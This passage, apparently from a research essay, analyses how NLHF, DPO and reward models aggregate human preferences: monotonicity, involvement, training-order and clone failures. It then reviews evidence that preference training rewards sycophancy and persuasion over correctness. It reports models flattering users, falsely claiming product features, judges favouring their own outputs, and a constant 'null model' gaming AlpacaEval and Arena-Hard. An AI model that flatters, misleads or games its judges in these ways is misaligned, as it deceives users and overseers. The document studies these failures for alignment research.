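The example about the sky shows how the von Neumann winner can fail by giving an answer less probability after a rater who ranks it first joins. Suppose there are nine raters, three with each of the original rankings, so that the sentence, the paragraph and the page each get a third. A tenth rater ranks the sentence first, the page second and the paragraph last. The paragraph now loses to the sentence by more and beats the page by less. Both changes help the page, which beats the sentence. The sentence and the paragraph each drop to a quarter, and the page rises to a half. The new rater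 may not mind, because their least favourite answer has also become less likely.

DPO fails for a different reason. In the Bradley–Terry model, beating a strong response counts for more than beating a weak one, as in chess ratings. Holliday and colleagues start with three raters who rank three responses A, C, B; C, A, B; and C, B, A, so C is the strongest. They then add a rater who ranks them A, B, C. This rater prefers A to B but also prefers B to C, so B's fitted score rises more than A's. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and almost never gives C, then with τ = 1 the probability of A falls from 75.9% to 75%.

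The loss can be much larger when the starting probabilities are extreme. In one example with real ballots and a real starting model, adding a rater who ranked a response first cut that response's probability under DPO from 87% to 27%. In another, adding a rater who ranked a response last raised its probability from 7% to nearly 100%. DPO ranks responses by Borda score if everyone submits a complete ranking and the starting model gives each response the same probability. But a standard probabilistic form of Borda's rule satisfies both involvement axioms, so it responds to new voters differently from DPO.

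### Training in stages

Developers often train a model in several stages, each starting from the result of the one before. A method is *commutative* if training on two sets of ballots in either order gives the same final policy. DPO is commutative, at least in this idealised form, because each stage multiplies a response's probability by a factor that depends only on the ballots. Bayesian updating is commutative for the same reason.

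In NLHF, the factor also depends on the policy, because a response's payoff is its win rate against that policy, so the order of training can affect the result. A model that starts by giving the three answers about the sky equally often does not change when trained on the cyclic ballots, because the equal mixture is already the equilibrium. Training it next on one rater who prefers the sentence shifts it towards the sentence. If it is trained on that rater first, the cyclic ballots then change the shifted policy, because the page beats the sentence.

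It is debatable whether this is a fault. As τ approaches zero, the last set of ballots comes to determine the result, and a developer may want the final stage to have that much influence. A developer who wants all raters to count equally can pool the ballots and train once. But if the order of the stages depends only on when the data happened to arrive, a model trained with NLHF will be affected by that timing.

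### How often the failures occur

Holliday and colleagues looked for these failures in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which people rank responses to prompts. It contains 1,399 sets of rankings, each with four responses and an average of about 17 raters. They took starting probabilities from three open models, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral Nemo, and calculated each method's exact result before and after changing or removing one rater's ballot. They counted a failure only if a response's probability moved in the wrong direction by at least one percentage point.

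In most sets, no single rater could move any response by that much, so the table gives each rate twice. The ranges cover the three starting models. DPO's rates exclude 79 sets for which its solution is not well defined.

| Failure | Share of all sets | Share of sets that are sensitive to one rater |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF, monotonicity (τ = 0.01) | 0.4–1.0% | 3.5–6.6% |
| NLHF, involvement (τ = 0.01) | 0.4–1.1% | 4.1–10.1% |
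| DPO, involvement (τ = 0.1) | 1.2–1.7% | 13.9–19.6% |

The two values of τ are not directly comparable, because NLHF's payoff is a probability and DPO's is a difference in scores. At these settings, DPO fails involvement more often than NLHF. But at τ = 0.0005, NLHF's involvement failures reach 18% of the sensitive sets for one starting model. At τ = 0.1, Holliday and colleagues found no monotonicity or involvement failures for NLHF, although both remain possible in theory.

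The median failure changes a response's probability by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points, which is a lot for one ballot out of 17. Some of DPO's involvement failures are much larger. DPO's failures depend heavily on the starting model. When all four responses start out equally likely, DPO's involvement failures become negligible, but NLHF still has large ones.

Holliday and colleagues consider the second column of percentages more relevant, because a low failure rate is hardly reassuring if it only reflects how rarely a single vote matters. A set of ballots counts as a failure if even one of the many possible changes to it has the wrong effect. The 4% to 10% for NLHF is therefore a share of sets, and the share of influential votes that backfire could be much lower. But the test changes only one ballot at a time, so it misses failures that require several raters to change their minds together.

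The order of training matters far more often. Holliday and colleagues split the raters in each set into two groups and applied NLHF to them in both orders, with τ = 0.01. In about 18% to 21% of sets, the two orders led to final policies that differed by at least one percentage point for some split. The true share may be higher, since they did not try every split. Among these sets, the median difference was at least 35 points, measured as the share of probability that would have to move to turn one policy into the other. In one case, training in one order produced a policy that gave the fourth response almost every time, while the reverse order produced one that gave the second.

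### What training runs reproduced

These figures are for exact solutions, which a trained network may not reach, so Holliday and colleagues trained the three models on individual sets of rankings that they expected to change the model noticeably. DPO matched the calculations closely and reproduced 65 of the 67 predicted involvement failures. A single model trained on 154 sets at once departed further from the predictions, because what it learned from one set affected its responses to others.

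Nash-MD, the training algorithm for NLHF, matched its theory less well. In some cases, raters strongly supported a response that the starting model almost never gave. The exact solution gave that response nearly every time, but Nash-MD moved towards another that the starting model gave more often. Changing the training settings did not fix this. Monotonicity and involvement failures were infrequent and mostly small, and Nash-MD runs reproduced the predicted failures less reliably than DPO runs did. Large differences between the two training orders appeared in at least a third of the cases where the theory predicted them.

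A training algorithm that misses its target may avoid some of the target's faults, but it may also lose the target's good properties, including the two axioms that Brandl and colleagues used to justify the target.

### Duplicates and near-duplicates

A language model can express the same answer in many ways, so a good target should not depend on how many versions of an answer are available. When exact copies of a response are added, the original and its copies share the probability that the von Neumann winner gave the original, and every other response keeps its own.

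Reward models are sensitive to copies because a copy changes the pool of opponents. In the cycle with majorities of 60%, 70% and 80%, B and C have the same Borda score if the pool contains each response once. Adding a copy of A puts C first, since C does best against A, while adding a copy of C puts B first. Developers can often find and merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to remove. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that standard reward learning is not robust to near-copies either, however similar they are.

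Procaccia and colleagues also propose a remedy that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. They place the responses in a space where similar ones are close together, and weight each by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response. Ten paraphrases of one answer then share roughly the weight that a single version would get. The result depends on how the developer measures similarity, so someone still has to decide when two responses count as the same answer.

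Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can also shift a maximal lottery, however close they are to the original. Suppose A beats B with 50.1% of the votes, so the target always gives A. If we add a slightly improved version of B that beats both A and the original B with 50.1%, the target always gives the new version, and A's probability drops from 100% to zero. This may be the right result, because a majority prefers the new version to A. If no contest is nearly tied, a sufficiently close copy mostly takes probability from its original and barely affects the rest.

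A KL penalty weakens the protection against clones. Suppose half the raters prefer A to both versions of B, and the other half prefer both versions to A. The starting model gives A half the time and each version of B a quarter of the time. If raters are indifferent between the two versions of B, NLHF gives A half the time. But if everyone prefers the first version to the second, A's share rises to 58.5% with τ = 0.1, even though no one's opinion of A has changed. The second version loses probability, and the penalty prevents all of it from moving to the first, so some goes to A.

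### Rare faults or a faulty principle?

Holliday and colleagues say one could treat such failures as serious only if they happen often, or as a sign that the method chooses winners on a mistaken principle, which would cast doubt on its results even where no failure occurs. They do not call either method fundamentally misconceived, but they think the failures should make developers more humble about how well these methods align models with human preferences.

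On the first view, the monotonicity and involvement failures are fairly mild. NLHF's affected about 1% of sets or fewer at τ = 0.01, and DPO, which developers already use widely, fails involvement more often at its usual setting. CoVal's panels are also small. With thousands of raters, a single ballot would hardly matter, though a shift in opinion across a whole group still could. The order of training looks like a more serious problem in practice. It could change the result by at least one percentage point in about a fifth of sets, and by 35 points or more in at least half of those.

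The second view depends on what the probabilities are for. If a response's probability is meant to reflect its support, then a target that lowers it when support rises is based on the wrong principle. But the von Neumann winner's probabilities are set so that no opponent can beat the mixture. When A gains votes against B, opponents have more reason to choose A, and the policy needs more of C to counter them. A's probability therefore falls as a result of the aim itself. Someone who wants an unbeaten policy can accept this, but a rater who moved A up and then sees it less often has good reason to complain.

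The maximal lottery is not monotonic, but under the theorem's conditions it is the only rule that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. A monotonic rule must therefore give up at least one of them, so either pooling two groups can overturn a policy they agree on, or variants of one response can change how probability is divided. Holliday and colleagues remark that the two consistency axioms are not clearly more compelling than monotonicity. Protection against duplicates is unusually important for a language model, because paraphrases are very common and cycles seem to be uncommon. The KL penalty complicates this argument, since at the settings used in practice it gives up some of that protection without restoring monotonicity.

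## When winning the comparison is not being better

A von Neumann winner is unbeaten only in the judgment of whoever compares the answers. If the judge makes mistakes, a policy can win with answers that look better than they are. The objection can be put as an argument:

1. Whether a policy has win-rate dominance depends only on the judge's preferences.
2. The competing policies include those that give false or flattering answers.
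3. On some prompts, the judge prefers one false or flattering answer to every other answer.
4. That answer is then the Condorcet winner, so without a KL penalty the von Neumann winner gives it every time.

The conclusion follows even if only a bare majority prefers the false answer, but the false answer has to beat the best honest answer, not just a clumsy one. If several false answers each beat every honest answer but form a cycle among themselves, the target policy mixes them and still never gives an honest one.

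Win-rate dominance is defined in terms of the judge's preferences, which is harmless in matters of taste. If someone asks for a cheerful birthday poem, the version people prefer is the better one. The definition also covers every competing policy, although training may never find the worst of them. So the argument depends mostly on how often judges prefer a false or flattering answer to every honest one.

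### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose careful raters cast 70% of the votes and choose the honest answer 70% of the time, while careless raters cast the other 30%. If the careless raters choose at random, the honest answer still wins 64% of the votes. If they all choose the more confident answer, and that answer is false, the honest answer gets only 49% and the target excludes it entirely. Win-rate dominance tolerates random errors well because they shrink a majority without reversing it, but shared errors can reverse it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, and that checking whether they agree with one another won't remove it.

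Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models how this happens. Let Δ be how much better the honest answer is, as a rater would judge it after taking in everything relevant. The rater's actual choice follows

$$\log\frac{P(\text{honest} \succ \text{false})}{P(\text{false} \succ \text{honest})} \;=\; b + a\,\Delta,$$

where a measures attention and b is a bias towards features that are easy to see, such as length, format or confidence. With Δ = 1, b = −0.2 and a = 0.1, the honest answer wins 47.5% of votes. More votes would only confirm that it loses. If raters paid five times as much attention, it would win 57%.

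An even split can therefore mean that two answers are about equally good or that one is much better in a way few raters notice, and comparisons alone don't show which. Even without bias, the number of votes needed to find the better answer grows as 1/(aΔ)², so halving the share of raters who notice the difference quadruples the votes needed.

### Do people prefer agreement to correction?

Much of the evidence concerns *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter the user when it should not. An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), tested responses to common misconceptions. The model used to score responses when training Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a baseline truthful one 95% of the time. A more helpful truthful answer usually beat the sycophantic one, but still lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.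 Crowd workers also tended to prefer the helpful truthful answer, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The 95% figure therefore supports the objection much less than it seems to, because the target would select the best honest answer, not the baseline one.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) later looked directly at data developers train on, examining 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The responses raters preferred contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Validation may be what a distressed user needs, so this result alone doesn't show that the raters were wrong.

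*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. A language model graded how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On 299 examples, its verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority 92% of the time. The last column below leaves out pairs in which both responses agreed equally.

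| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equally | Less | Share choosing the more agreeable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this preference is appropriate. In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable response led by over 14 percentage points when the user's factual claim was valid. The preference is worrying when the user is wrong. On invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable response led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches flattery mainly for particular kinds of claims and with particular ways of collecting votes.

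A small average preference is less reassuring under win-rate dominance than under a method that adjusts the policy in proportion to the preference. If two answers were otherwise equal and 52% of raters chose the more agreeable one, a policy that met the target would always give that one. But the responses in these pairs also differed in accuracy, clarity and other ways, so the percentages don't show which answer would win if both were as good as possible.

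Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) come closer to testing this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. With best-of-n sampling, drawing more samples increased sycophancy on these questions and reduced it on the others. So the top-scoring response seems to be false for a sizeable minority of questions, although the judges were reward models and people might have chosen differently.

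### Training on approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the release, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, in which OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. The automated evaluations also generally looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

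The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It published no win rates, so we don't know whether the new version beat the old one in side-by-side comparisons, or by how much. Still, user approval was a reason to release the update, and the handful of experts who hesitated were right to do so. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when A/B results look good.

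Laboratory evidence that training makes models more convincing without making them more correct is weaker than its reputation suggests. The best-known study is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. RLHF raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely raised correctness. People also accepted wrong answers more often when they came from the RLHF-trained model, and for programs the rate rose from 30% to 48%.

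*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique in the blog series of the machine learning conference ICLR, found serious faults in the original paper's code. The code cut the passages so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model never saw the passage. When the critics repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not rerun the human study or the programming experiment, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

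The repaired experiment suggests that being right can be the easiest way to win when both the model and the judge can see the evidence. The faulty experiment is closer to a case where the judge cannot see the evidence and can reward only how convincing an argument sounds.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a more recent experiment, deliberately put the judges in this position. It studied shopping assistants trained to increase users' immediate satisfaction. The user asks for a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. Training made the assistant more likely to claim that the cheapest product had the feature. The share of cases with this claim rose from 21% to 85% when the assistant had no information about the feature, and from 12% to 68% when it had been told that the feature was missing. Separate multiple-choice questions suggested that training had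 changed what the model told users more than its ability to identify the facts. The models were small, and feedback collected after the purchase would probably have penalised the false claims.

### Biases of model judges

Model judges have biases too, including a preference for longer answers that people share. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier model that learned to write longer but worse answers when trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. In the Direct Nash Optimization experiments described earlier, where GPT-4o was both teacher and judge, training made one model's answers more than five times as long. A policy unbeaten on length-controlled win rates may lose on raw ones, so the developer has to decide which judge to optimize for.

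Judges can also show *self-preference*, favouring their own answers beyond their merits. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this by asking judges whether programs would pass particular tests, which a computer could check. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass a failing program of its own as one by an unrelated model, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. On an instruction-following benchmark, self-preference was stronger when judges compared two answers directly, as win-rate dominance requires, than when they scored each answer separately.

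In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that most measured self-preference comes from uncertainty. A model that got a question wrong is often unsure how to judge answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer by chance. To measure this effect, they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer and checked how often the judge chose that one. Across four earlier experimental designs, uncertainty explained about 90% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance. On AlpacaEval questions, the corrected bias was zero or slightly negative for Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, but it was still 5 percentage points at 7 billion and 12 at 32 billion.

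When win rate is the target, a policy can learn to exploit a judge that recognises and rewards its own style, because that judge makes the same error every time. Errors from confused judges are roughly random, so they mostly cancel out.

A judge may also favour models trained on its answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this *preference leakage* in their paper of that name. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 to write answers to 30,000 prompts, trained a separate copy of a smaller student model on each set of answers, and had the same three models judge the students. Their score is the percentage by which the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average of the win rates that two judges give that student. If two judges each gave their own student 62% of the wins and the other's student 38%, the score would be 24%.

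| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures are for GPT-4o and Gemini with one student. There was almost no leakage between GPT-4o and Llama. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the students learned from the judge's preferences by DPO instead of copying its answers. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' writing, but a small classifier told the students apart with 82% accuracy. Rewriting the answers in a different style roughly halved the bias between GPT and Gemini, so the judges seem to respond to style even though they can't identify its source.

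*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, by Zheng, Pang and colleagues, shows that a worthless policy can win. The researchers built a "null model" that returned the same text whatever the user asked, and they wrote that text without access to the benchmarks' questions. It got an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, which also uses a model as judge. The text was not a good answer to AlpacaEval's 805 different instructions, yet the judge preferred it to a strong model's real answers. The test doesn't show that the null model would beat every alternative. But the null model belongs to the class of all policies, so a policy that no alternative beats would have to at least tie with it under the same judge.

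### Choosing which model to submit

Developers can also benefit from a judge's errors without training on them, by testing several versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publishing only the best result. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each takes part in 1,000 comparisons. By luck alone, the top version's measured win rate will be about 2.4 percentage points too high on average. With 10,000 comparisons each, the average error falls to 0.8 points.

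More votes reduce the role of luck, but they don't help when the versions really differ in how well they please voters. The developer then picks the version those voters like most, even if part of its appeal is flattery. If a leaderboard published the results for every version tested, that would expose lucky results, but not a bias the voters share.

### Would a reward model do any better?

Ordinary RLHF learns from the same judges, so it leads to the same mistakes when the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the two targets coincide.

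When the reward model and the von Neumann winner differ, either one may be right. As shown earlier, a reward model can rank B first when narrow majorities prefer A to both B and C but nearly everyone prefers B to C. In an example of this kind from Xing, the von Neumann winner is right because A is the best answer, and raters just notice the difference between B and C more easily than the other differences. But the votes could be the same if A were flattering, B honest and C incoherent, and then the reward model would be right to rank the honest answer above the flattering one.

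The objection is therefore no reason to prefer reward models in general to win-rate dominance. It still counts in favor of methods that rely less on comparisons, such as checking answers against the facts.

### How much a bounded payoff helps

A win rate cannot exceed 1, while a reward has no upper limit, so a policy gains relatively less from fooling the judge when it is scored by win rate. Suppose one answer is preferred to another 60% of the time. Its advantage over an even match is 0.1 in win rate, or 0.41 points of reward under the Bradley–Terry model. A deceptive answer that fools the judge almost every time might have an advantage of about 0.5 in win rate, or 10 points of reward. The deceptive answer's advantage is then about 5 times as large as the ordinary one in win rate, and about 25 times as large in reward.

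With a KL penalty, this can make a large difference. Suppose the penalties are set so that the ordinary improvement multiplies an answer's odds by 2.7 under both methods, and the starting model gives the deceptive answer once in 1,000 responses and an honest one otherwise. Training towards the regularised equilibrium raises the deceptive answer's share of responses to 13%, while RLHF raises it to almost 100%. Shapira and colleagues describe the same weakness of unbounded rewards. Even if corrections score higher than sycophantic answers on average, a few sycophantic answers with extreme scores can dominate when optimisation is strong.

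The bound also helps when a network must do worse on some prompts to do better on others, as with the cautious and bold styles earlier. Suppose it can fool the judge completely on a tenth of prompts, but only by giving slightly worse answers on the rest. By win rate, this is worthwhile only if the network still wins at least 44% of the other comparisons. By average reward, with 10 points for each success, it is worthwhile even if the network wins only 25% of them.

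But if any policy is allowed and there is no KL penalty, the size of the payoff makes no difference, and both methods give the deceptive answer every time. The bound doesn't help with a mild bias either, since any majority is then enough to win.

### What the KL penalty prevents

The penalty is good at keeping out bizarre text like the null model's answer. Suppose a text beats every ordinary answer with certainty, and the ordinary answers tie with one another. With τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used, the penalty lets the odds of that text grow by a factor of at most about 10²⁷. A passage of 100 tokens, each with a one in ten chance, has a starting probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so it would remain practically impossible even after that increase.

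Ordinary flattery is much more common. If the starting model flatters the user 1% of the time and 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer, the trained model flatters the user over 99.9% of the time with a penalty strength of τ = 0.008. With τ = 0.1 the figure is only 2.7%, but a penalty that strong would equally hold back real improvements that raters prefer by the same margin. The penalty also cannot correct a starting model that already misleads people.

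Shapira and colleagues propose a more selective restriction, which forbids the trained model from endorsing users' false beliefs more often than the starting model did. They prove that subtracting a suitable penalty from the reward for each such endorsement meets this limit while changing the policy RLHF would otherwise produce as little as possible. A developer looking for an unbeaten policy could impose the same limit, as with the limit on dangerous answers described earlier. The difficulty is building a detector that recognises even implied endorsement of a false belief and that the model cannot learn to evade.

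### Better judges and checkable answers

A more direct remedy is to make the judge harder to fool. In Xing's model, this means raising raters' attention, for instance by giving them more time or pointing them to the relevant evidence. The choice of raters may matter too. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people are more likely to reward their own misconceptions when they rate answers to questions they wrote themselves. If so, independent raters would help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that raters' preference for agreement isn't concentrated where users need correction. Community Alignment's results are encouraging, but its questions and responses, as well as its raters, differ from those in the other datasets.

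Model judges can also be made less biased. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. When Li and colleagues adjusted a judge's scores using a separate set of examples, a measure of its bias towards related models fell from 17.8 to 7.3, but telling the judge about the bias did not help.

Written instructions for a model judge can encourage flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as empathy and social harmony, that they expected to push a judge towards agreement. They trained a small model using judges that either emphasised these values or played them down. Emphasising them raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

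When a computer can check the answer, the developer doesn't have to rely on opinion. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and these models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. In the main programming experiment, a program earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The models learned to write wrong programs that passed the tests people tried, though here too the experiment's code had cut some of the problem descriptions short. Automatic checks therefore help only with what they test, and they aren't available for much of what people ask, such as advice about a relationship.

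### When models know more than their judges

All these remedies require a person or test that can recognise the better answer. As models become more capable, they will give more answers that their judges cannot verify. Honest answers can still win if the best of them remains more convincing than the best false one. A more capable model can also make the truth easier to check, by quoting the decisive passage or explaining a proof in small steps, and training did favour the truth in the repaired question-answering experiment.

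Suppose judges prefer the honest answer on 95% of prompts, but on the other 5% they cannot tell which answer is true and prefer a false one 60% of the time. A policy that is honest on every prompt then loses, by 49.5% to 50.5%, to one that is honest only where the judges can check. If any policy is allowed, this less honest policy is the von Neumann winner. Detecting the gap between the two reliably would take nearly 40,000 votes.
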